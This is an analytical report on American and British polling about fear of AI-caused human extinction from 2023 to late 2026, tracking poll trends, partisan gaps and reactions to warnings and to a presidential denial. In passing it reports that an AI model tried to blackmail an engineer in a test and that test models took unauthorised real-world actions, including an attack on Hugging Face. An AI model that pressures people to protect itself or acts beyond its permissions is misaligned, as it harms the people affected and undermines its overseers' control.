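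In early 2025 governments turned from safety to competition. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, his first day back in office. A week later, American technology shares plunged because of the success of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 11 February Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

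The next prominent warnings came from outside government. On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. On 16 September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Biden, so voters in both parties could recognise someone on the list.

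On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

### Extinction concern fell and then recovered

Extinction concern was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. A YouGov poll from around the start of December 2024, reported in Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, put it clearly lower, at 36%. Later YouGov surveys found 37% in March 2025, 43% at the end of June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026.

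| Fieldwork | Very or somewhat concerned | Change since the previous poll | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | −3 | about ±3 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | −7 | about ±5 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 37% | +1 | ±5.7 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | +6 | ±5.7 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | +2 | ±5.5 |

Measured from April 2023, the fall was 10 points, which exceeds its margin of error of about 4 points, assuming the December 2024 poll was about as precise as YouGov's other polls of that size. The rise in spring 2025 exceeds its margin by less than a point, which rounding alone could explain. If the unrounded figures were 37.4% and 42.6%, the difference would be about 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

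Combining polls gives a firmer answer. The average of two polls has a margin of

$$m_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}}{2}$$

which is about 2.8 points for two polls at ±4. The two low readings average 36.5% and the two later ones 44%. The difference is 7.5 points and its margin about 4, so the recovery was very probably real. (Grouping the polls after seeing the results flatters the comparison a little, but not enough to change the answer.) By April 2026 concern was back where it had been three years earlier.

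Question order may have contributed to the last reading. In March 2025 the extinction question followed a list of fifteen possible harms from AI and a question about lost jobs. In 2026 it came immediately after a question about whether people trusted military leaders or AI systems more to decide on the use of deadly force, which may have made extinction come to mind more easily.

The share who were not sure also grew, from 11% in November 2023 to 15% in March 2025 and 18% in April 2026. Leaving them out makes both the fall and the recovery in concern look slightly larger. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% that November, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. The share who were not at all concerned fell from 22% to 16% between March 2025 and April 2026, also a larger change than chance would easily produce.

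By March 2025, young adults were no longer more concerned than older ones. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. The shares were 27% and 35% in March 2025, and 43% and 44% in April 2026. Each group had fewer than 300 people in the later polls, but a fall from 60% to 27% is far too large to be due to chance. Young adults thus account for much of the national decline. Adults aged 65 and over, who had been the least worried, became more worried over the three years.

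### How the warnings line up with the changes

Repetition cannot easily explain a fall in belief. In laboratory studies, people still find a statement somewhat more believable weeks after first seeing it. Hearing the extinction claim again in 2024 would not have made it less familiar to people who had heard it in 2023, so their belief should have levelled off. Zaller's account of how people answer polls fits better, because respondents draw on whatever is on their minds, and fewer of them had a recent warning in mind in December 2024. A year of harmless chatbots could also have lowered belief.

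The political turn came too late to have caused the decline, since concern had already fallen to 36% seven weeks before Trump's inauguration. It also did not lower concern much further. The March 2025 poll, conducted less than a month after Vance's speech, found no change, though a drop of a few points would be within its margin of error.

"AI 2027" was the only one of the period's main warnings published between the March and June 2025 polls, but it is unlikely to have caused the rise by itself. Six per cent of American adults is about 16 million people, far more than are likely to have read a long technical scenario on a website, so most of its effect would have had to come through news coverage and conversation. People also had other reasons to worry that spring. In May, Anthropic reported that one of its models had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test, and Amodei warned that AI could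 eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

Concern rose by 2 points between the polls of June 2025 and April 2026, and the book and the superintelligence statement both appeared in that period. A poll of 1,100 people cannot reliably detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which here would be about 4 points. So the two warnings may have had a small effect, but a large and lasting one is unlikely. The April poll provides no evidence about the effect of the employees' letter, which came nearly four months later.

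In December 2024, when concern was at its low point, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. This fits an explanation based on warnings, since people who follow the subject would have heard the most of them. But they may also have become interested in AI because it frightened them, and Monmouth's polls of 2015 and 2023 had found no such pattern. Working in the technology industry also seems to make little difference. In a YouGov survey of early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults, though the survey asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

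### General unease rose early and stayed level

Pew Research Center's series on general unease looks much more like the predicted rise and plateau. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives six years of answers on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) records how much people had heard or read about AI.

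| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| February 2026 | – | – | 48% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | – |

Concern rose by 14 points while the share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7. That share then grew by another 15 points, but concern stayed within 2 points of its earlier level. We would expect this pattern if each new encounter with news about AI adds less concern than the one before. Pew dropped a definition of AI from the first question after 2021 and from the second in 2026, but these small wording changes don't affect the main comparison.

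The plateau does not appear in every age group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 kept climbing, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same three years. These opposite changes of about 12 points left the national figure unchanged. Diminishing returns would have made every group level off, so the national figure is flat partly by coincidence.

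Pew's question is also a weak measure of concern about extinction. It is about AI in daily life, and when Pew asked people in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. It measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who is already more concerned than excited will give the same answer after coming to fear extinction. Pew's figure also plateaued while extinction concern fell and then recovered. Extinction concern fell by 7 points between late 2023 and late 2024, while Pew's figure fell by 1 point between the summers of those years. Among adults under 30, extinction concern dropped by more than half between April 2023 and March 2025, though their general unease was higher in June 2025 than in 2023.

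### Use, jobs and distrust of companies

Warnings compete with other explanations for the recovery, and the simplest is that more people were using AI. In YouGov's surveys the share who used AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% in March 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Frequent users had been more afraid of extinction than people who never used AI in 2023, by 63% to 37%. If that gap still held and use itself caused it, moving 9% of the population from one group to the other would raise national concern by

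$$0.09 \times (63 - 37) \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The actual rise was 8 points. Growing use also does not explain the earlier fall in extinction concern, in 2024. Pew found that the share of people who interacted with AI several times a day or more rose from 22% to 27% between February and August of that year.

Workers' fear for their own jobs hardly changed. The share who told YouGov they were concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Answers to another YouGov question fit poorly with the idea that job fears raised extinction concern. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while extinction concern rose in the last months of that period. The share expecting fewer jobs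 was back up to 41% by April 2026.

Other pollsters found growing worry about work, but mostly after the spring of 2025. The share of employed adults who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). People are more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs in the country over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. When YouGov (2026) asked people in May 2026 how worried they were about the jobs they and their families depended on, the answers split almost evenly between "very", "somewhat", "slightly" and "not at all". Job fears could have helped keep extinction concern high in 2026, but they are a poor explanation for its rise in the spring of 2025.

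Distrust of AI companies does not explain the trend in fear of extinction any better. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. If distrust of business drove fear of extinction, that fear should have fallen between 2024 and 2026.

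### A general souring on AI

A more promising explanation is that people may answer the extinction question partly from their general feeling about AI. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Extinction concern fell and rose in much the same way.

YouGov's own polls support this reading. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, a larger rise than in concern about extinction, and was 46% in April 2026. Between March and June 2025, the share who were very concerned also rose 5 points for each of four ordinary harms (deepfakes, dependency on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact) and 2 points for extinction. If warnings about extinction had driven the rise in concern, concern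 about extinction should have risen the most.

Pew's results conflict with YouGov's. Pew's panel showed no increase in general unease in June 2025, two weeks before YouGov's poll, and Pew recruits its respondents at random, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers. YouGov might have drawn an unusually pessimistic sample that month, which would have made the answers more negative on every question. But a new sample in April 2026 gave nearly the same results for both extinction and society, so an unusual sample is not the most likely explanation. The questions also differ, which could explain the conflict. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 38% did so in 2025. Someone in that group could grow more negative about AI's effect on society and still give Pew the same answer.

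Two of the fifteen harms on YouGov's list stand out over the longer period from March 2025 to April 2026. The share of people very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57%, and the share very concerned about worsening mental health rose from 33% to 43%. The rise in concern about mental health followed news of lawsuits over the suicides of young chatbot users. Declining oversight is the harm on the list closest to the argument that people might lose control of AI, so this part of the case for extinction risk may have spread further than the conclusion itself. But the phrase also covers cases such as a bank letting software refuse loans, and most people probably had something like that in mind.

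### The same people, asked twice

None of these published trends follows individuals from one survey to the next, so a change can partly reflect who happened to answer each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reduced the problem by going back to the same people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 adults who answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. When the same people answer twice, the margin on the change shrinks according to how closely their two answers agree:

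$$m_{\text{same people}} \approx m_{\text{separate samples}} \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the first and second answers. Reinterviewing the same people reduced the margin of error from about ±4.8 points to ±3.7 for the share who expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years.

| Change from February–March to June–July 2026 | Comparing the two full samples | Same people, with 95% interval |
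|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | −2.4 | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | +11.8 | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Expectations of harm did not grow, and a rise of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The correlation between people's first and second answers on AI's impact was 0.64, so many people moved a step up or down the scale, but these changes roughly cancelled out. Some people had changed their minds, and others had probably never had a settled view.

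Opposition to local data centres, by contrast, rose from 49% to 61% of the full samples in four months. So Americans can change their minds about AI quickly, and a survey of this size can detect the change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that the shift was confined to data centres, while broader views of AI remained stable.

Seb Wride, head of research at the polling company Public First, disagrees. His company surveyed 2,007 adults in August 2026 for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), Wride attributes the rising opposition to "growing concern about AI in general" as well as to water and energy use. The Annenberg panel is better evidence on this point because it followed the same people over time, and they became much more hostile to data centres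 without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Wride could still be partly right if a planning dispute gave people their first practical way to act on a worry they already had.

Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction are apparently hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority, much as Lenz's work on party positions and voting would suggest. In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, and a quarter of all voters did so without ranking AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else who named AI as a top issue. The figures are rounded, so the small difference may not exist.

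The Annenberg survey had no question about extinction, and its interviews ended on 19 July, nine days before the employees' letter. Its results rule out a growing expectation of harm in the spring and early summer of 2026, but the survey could have missed a change in views on extinction alone.

### The first party gaps

If the political turn of 2025 had worked as an elite cue, Republicans should have become less worried than Democrats. Conservatives and liberals did not clearly differ in 2023, when 45% and 42% respectively were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In March 2025, after Vance's speech, 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were concerned.

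Democrats and Republicans first differed noticeably in the YouGov survey of 18 February to 1 March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The survey had 2,177 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference between the parties is about 7 points, and the 9-point gap is probably real. But the question did not mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear or biological weapons. A month later, YouGov asked about AI by name in a smaller survey and found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned. That 4-point gap is well within the survey's margin of error of about 10 points.

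| Question and date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, March 2025 | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, March–April 2026 | 52% | 38% | 48% |
| AI is advancing too quickly, May–June 2026 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative, June–July 2026 | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI, June–July 2026 | 80% | 61% | 58% |
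| Worried about losing job or hours to AI (employed people), spring 2026 | 50% | 41% | 32% |

The first two rows come from YouGov's AI surveys, the third from YouGov (2026), and the rest from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, so its independents are a much smaller group.

Between March 2025 and April 2026, extinction concern rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, and both changes exceed their margins of error. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when people hear a warning and no leader they trust contradicts it. Vance had argued that worrying about safety would make America lose the lead in AI, but this argument did not deny that AI could kill people. Republicans who distrusted technology companies could also find allies, such as Bannon, among the people giving these warnings.

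Independents showed no change. They tend to follow politics less closely than partisans, so fewer warnings may have reached them. But the margin of error on their change is about 9 points, so a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected.

The parties were much further apart on what to do about AI and on its economic effects. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had regulated too little, and employed Democrats were 18 points more likely to worry about their jobs. Both subjects are part of older party disputes over the role of government and the protection of workers. Extinction had not clearly become part of those disputes by the spring of 2026, so a party leader's statement could still have moved many voters who had no partisan position on it.

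## Company leaders' warnings and the president's denial, September to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, Americans' belief in AI extinction risk did not yet differ clearly by party, so a party leader's statement could still have moved many voters. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Days earlier, staff and leaders of AI companies had issued some of their bluntest warnings yet. Zaller's model predicts that when leaders disagree like this, their followers' opinions diverge.

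Polls from September 2026 show liberals much more worried than conservatives. The president's denial may have kept Republicans from becoming more worried while the warnings persuaded other people. Liberals may also have become much more worried than conservatives before he spoke, and the warnings may have raised concern in both parties or in neither. How to interpret the polls depends largely on when each pollster did its interviews.

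### A week of warnings

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) dates his post to 8 September, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, puts it on Monday, which was the 7th. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

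Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan points out that this time, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with the departing researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

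In a long essay that the *New York Times* covered on 12 September, Amodei then asked the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, and Axios later named Hassabis as another supporter. All four men had been warning about AI for years, so a theory based on repetition would predict little further effect. But Altman and Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter, so their support for a slowdown was less expected than their warnings, and Cohen's welfare experiment suggests that unexpected positions can persuade more.

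Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, had already introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until the government created a federal regulator. After Trump's remark, voters therefore had leaders on opposite sides of the issue, although the division did not strictly follow party lines. Musk had spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024, so some Republicans had a reason to listen to Musk on AI as well.

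Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements were about policy and gave his supporters no clear reason to revise their view of extinction risk, because he could accept guardrails against fraud or hacking and still think the risk was a hoax.

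Other news could also have changed people's minds. During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. On 8 September, the week Coxon resigned, it briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. A mid-September poll measures the response to all of these events together. Engagious's August focus groups suggest that the hacking may have persuaded people more than any famous person did.

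### Which interviews came before the president's remark

On 16 September, two days after Trump's remark, Pew published a report headed "Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs". Pew had done the interviews from 22 to 28 June, so the remark could not have affected the answers.

YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. It had put this comparison online by 15 September, so most of the interviews probably took place before the remark. However, YouGov can question thousands of people in a day, so it could have run the survey on the 14th.

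*Politico*'s poll began before that date and ended after it. Public First, which had surveyed Americans about data centres in August, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds.

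*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, after the remark. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov ran its regular poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

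Quinnipiac University Poll released its survey on 30 September. Its previous AI poll came out a week after the last interview, so if the gap was similar this time, interviews ended around 23 September. The last two polls came out in October. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

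| Interviews | Poll | What it asked about | Result | Before or after 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results online by 15 September | YouGov | Concern that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | Probably before |
| 13–15 September | *Politico* | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher | Both |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Whether to prioritise safety or innovation | 76% safety | After |
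| Results online by 18 September | CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried | Unclear |
| 18–21 September | YouGov for *The Economist* | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: Democrats 53%, Republicans 29% | After |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Probably after |
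| Published 8 October | AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | Probably after |
| 9–13 October | Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good | After |

Each row uses a different question, so the 73% and 63% figures do not show a rise in late September. The measurable changes come from pollsters who repeated their own questions.

### Did the warnings raise concern generally?

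According to Landymore's headline, most Americans are "now" terrified of AI, which implies that they were calmer before. The *Politico* figures don't show whether fear has increased, because they measure opinion at only one point in time. "Terrified" is also a strong word for the 26% who chose "moderate".

Quinnipiac asked a broader question in both March and September, which was whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm, compared with 53% in September. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the two samples were about the same size, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points before weighting, so a rise of more than 2 or 3 points is unlikely. General pessimism about AI did not grow noticeably between March and late September, even though the second poll followed the hacking, Coxon's resignation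 and Amodei's essay.

People could become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life. Quinnipiac's 73% figure cannot show whether they did, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, infers from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk of extinction. This is reasonable, but Quinnipiac asked about concern, not how likely people thought extinction was.

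Many of them may also have had a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Coxon and his colleagues had mainly warned about AI that its makers could not control. If those warnings had succeeded, a survey taken soon afterward might have found more people choosing the agents, but without an earlier poll we can't tell whether 33% was already an increase.

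Roser's comparison, published in November, covers five surveys. In each, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, which is good evidence that the negative mood does not depend on one pollster's wording. The mood also predates the September warnings. Four of the surveys date from before September: Quinnipiac's in March, Gallup's in May, Pew's in June, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's in June and July. The Ipsos survey came later. In the series from Pew Research Center (2026), the big rise had come by the summer of 2023.

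Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, not panels that anyone can join. He cites a poll of the second kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless or joking respondents most distort estimates of how many people hold rare, extreme views. *Politico*'s 17% who were "almost certain" could include some of these respondents, since that poll was also online. Harris and Trump voters gave this answer about equally often, as they would if they were clicking at random, but sincere belief could also explain it.

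About half of *Politico*'s respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% put the warnings down to marketing. Yet only 24% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Many people nevertheless wanted something close to what Amodei had proposed. Given a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% of *Politico*'s respondents chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac's figure for stopping is probably lower because some people who would choose a pause over continuing prefer a slowdown. In *Politico*'s poll, 63% saw a moderate risk or worse and 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

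### Britain

British voters heard many of the same warnings, but Trump does not lead any of their parties, so his denial should have affected them less. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew and links the timing to a week of warnings. This fits the idea that the warnings, or the events behind them, could raise worry by themselves. The finding is weaker evidence about extinction, because people worried about the impact of AI may be thinking of lost jobs or fraud.

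On 10 September, two days before the coverage of Amodei's essay, YouGov asked Britons directly whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life*, 2026). The answers cannot be added to YouGov's older series, in which respondents picked three options, and they were collected too early to reflect Amodei's proposal or Trump's reply.

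British opinion also shows that voters can divide along party lines over AI without an American president prompting them. Before September, YouGov found that 47% of Britons supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was 55–58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, but 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform UK voters. New taxes usually divide the left from the right, so this gap may have little to do with fear of AI.

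### The gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By mid-September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov compares these figures directly, which suggests that it repeated the question introduced in YouGov (2023). The share of conservatives who were concerned went from 3 points above the share of liberals to 17 points below it, almost entirely because concern among liberals rose by 19 points.

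Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on their change would be about 8 points before weighting, so the 19-point rise among them is very unlikely to be due to chance. If three in ten adults are liberals and other people's views stayed the same, that rise would add nearly 6 points to the national figure.

The conservative figure barely differs between the two dates, but extinction concern among Republicans was 35% in March 2025 and 48% in the spring of 2026. Conservatives probably became less worried and then more worried again. Comparing only the end points would hide that and could give the false impression that conservatives had ignored every warning for three years.

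An earlier survey helps to date the split. In October 2025 (the date given in Travis M.'s longer report on the study), Clearer Thinking, a website that offers decision-making tools, asked Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. The survey could have missed a small gap, and it averaged many kinds of worry, but a divide as wide as the one YouGov found in September would probably have shown up if it had applied to AI in general.

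YouGov polls in early 2026 showed the first signs of a party gap on extinction, but the gap wasn't clear when the question named AI. Roser reports that in June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The survey included 3,488 people, so that difference is probably real.

The gap therefore seems to have opened between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, although no series measured it by ideology between those dates. Liberals tend to hold stronger party views than Democrats, who include many moderates, so some of the apparent widening between spring and September may come from comparing results split by party with results split by ideology.

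Why liberals moved is less clear. Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans had turned against climate science partly because they heard Democrats champion it. Liberals may likewise have grown warier of AI because a president they disliked promoted it. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI policy, but 95% disapproved of him as president, so they may dislike everything he does. Worry about jobs is another possible cause, since employed Democrats had been much more worried than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. Whatever the cause, it was probably affecting liberals before 14 September.

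### Did the denial hold Republicans back?

A denial can keep belief from rising, but polls cannot show directly whether it did. The best indirect evidence would be a question that YouGov or another pollster asked Republicans just before 14 September and repeated a week later. No pollster appears to have published one.

*Politico*'s poll comes closest, because it was under way when Trump spoke. Public First could compare the Trump voters it questioned on the 13th with those it questioned on the 15th. If Trump voters made up a third of the sample and answered at an even rate, about 230 would have answered each day. The margin of error on the difference would then be roughly 9 points, so a smaller drop might not be detected. People who answer on the first day of a survey may also differ from those who answer on the last.

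Over all three days, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If each group was about a third of the sample, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this large. Most of the president's voters held a view he was calling a hoax, although some of them answered before he said it.

*Trump and AI* gives a clearer picture of the days just after the remark. It found that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. The questionnaire first asked whether respondents approved of Trump and of his AI policy, which should have encouraged loyal answers. But safety was an easy choice, because few people say they are against it, and someone worried about chatbots' effects on children would also choose it.

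The same poll suggests that many Republicans did not know where Trump stood on AI. Seventy-seven per cent approved of him as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Forty-two per cent of Republicans thought he prioritised innovation, 28% thought he prioritised safety and 30% were not sure. In Zaller's model, people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and in those two days most Republicans had apparently not registered that Trump put innovation first. Since 73% put safety first themselves and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15% must have known his position and disagreed with it.

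By the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, the gap between the parties was 24 points. The tables cover 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). If each party had around 450 people, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points before weighting, so chance does not explain it. The gap is what one would expect if the president's remark had taken a few days to spread, but the question was about how serious the risks of AI were, so the answers may also reflect existing party differences over jobs, regulation and other subjects.

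To compare gaps at different levels of agreement, the bell-curve conversion from the repetition experiments is useful again:

$$\text{gap} = \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{left}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{right}})$$

Here $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the shares giving an answer in the left-leaning and right-leaning groups, and the result is in standard deviations.

| Interviews | Answer | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
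|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 | −0.08 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 | 0.18 |
| Online by 15 September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 | 0.43 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 | 0.27 |
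| 13–15 September 2026 | Prefer to pause development | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% | 14 | 0.35 |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | Democrats 80% | Republicans 73% | 7 | 0.23 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 | 0.63 |

Even after conversion, the September gaps range from 0.23 to 0.63. The wording and the groups evidently matter a great deal, so the rows cannot be read as a trend. Only the two rows on AI ending humanity can be fairly compared, and the later one probably predates the remark. Within *Politico*'s poll, voters differed more over a pause than over the risk, and they hardly differed in how often they called destruction almost certain. Party loyalty seems to have affected what people wanted done more than what they believed about extinction, as the difference between beliefs about facts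 and preferences about policy would suggest.

### How the pattern compares with the prediction

Liberals became more concerned, as Zaller's model would predict, but conservatives did not clearly become less concerned. Trump's denial may still have worked, if the warnings raised conservatives' concern and the denial lowered it by about the same amount. But their concern would also have stayed flat if neither had much effect on them.

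The order of events suggests that the gap existed before the remark. Pew found a difference in June, and YouGov had published its 17-point gap by the day after the remark. Trump had been promoting AI as an economic priority well before then, so his supporters may have picked up a milder cue earlier. But extinction concern among Republicans had risen while he was in office and promoting AI, so his general enthusiasm had not prevented the rise.

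The model also predicts that people who follow the news closely will divide first. The published September figures do not show whether this happened, but the high share of Republicans who were unsure about Trump's AI policy is consistent with it, because less attentive supporters would take longer to learn his position.

The figure for independents in the Economist/YouGov poll was 45%, 8 points below the Democrats and 16 above the Republicans. If company leaders had persuaded people who had no party leader to follow, more independents should have come to accept the warning. That may have happened, but the question also included jobs and fraud, and independents had no reason to reject a warning about those either. The new figure also cannot show whether their concern about extinction had changed since the spring.

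### Polls in October and after

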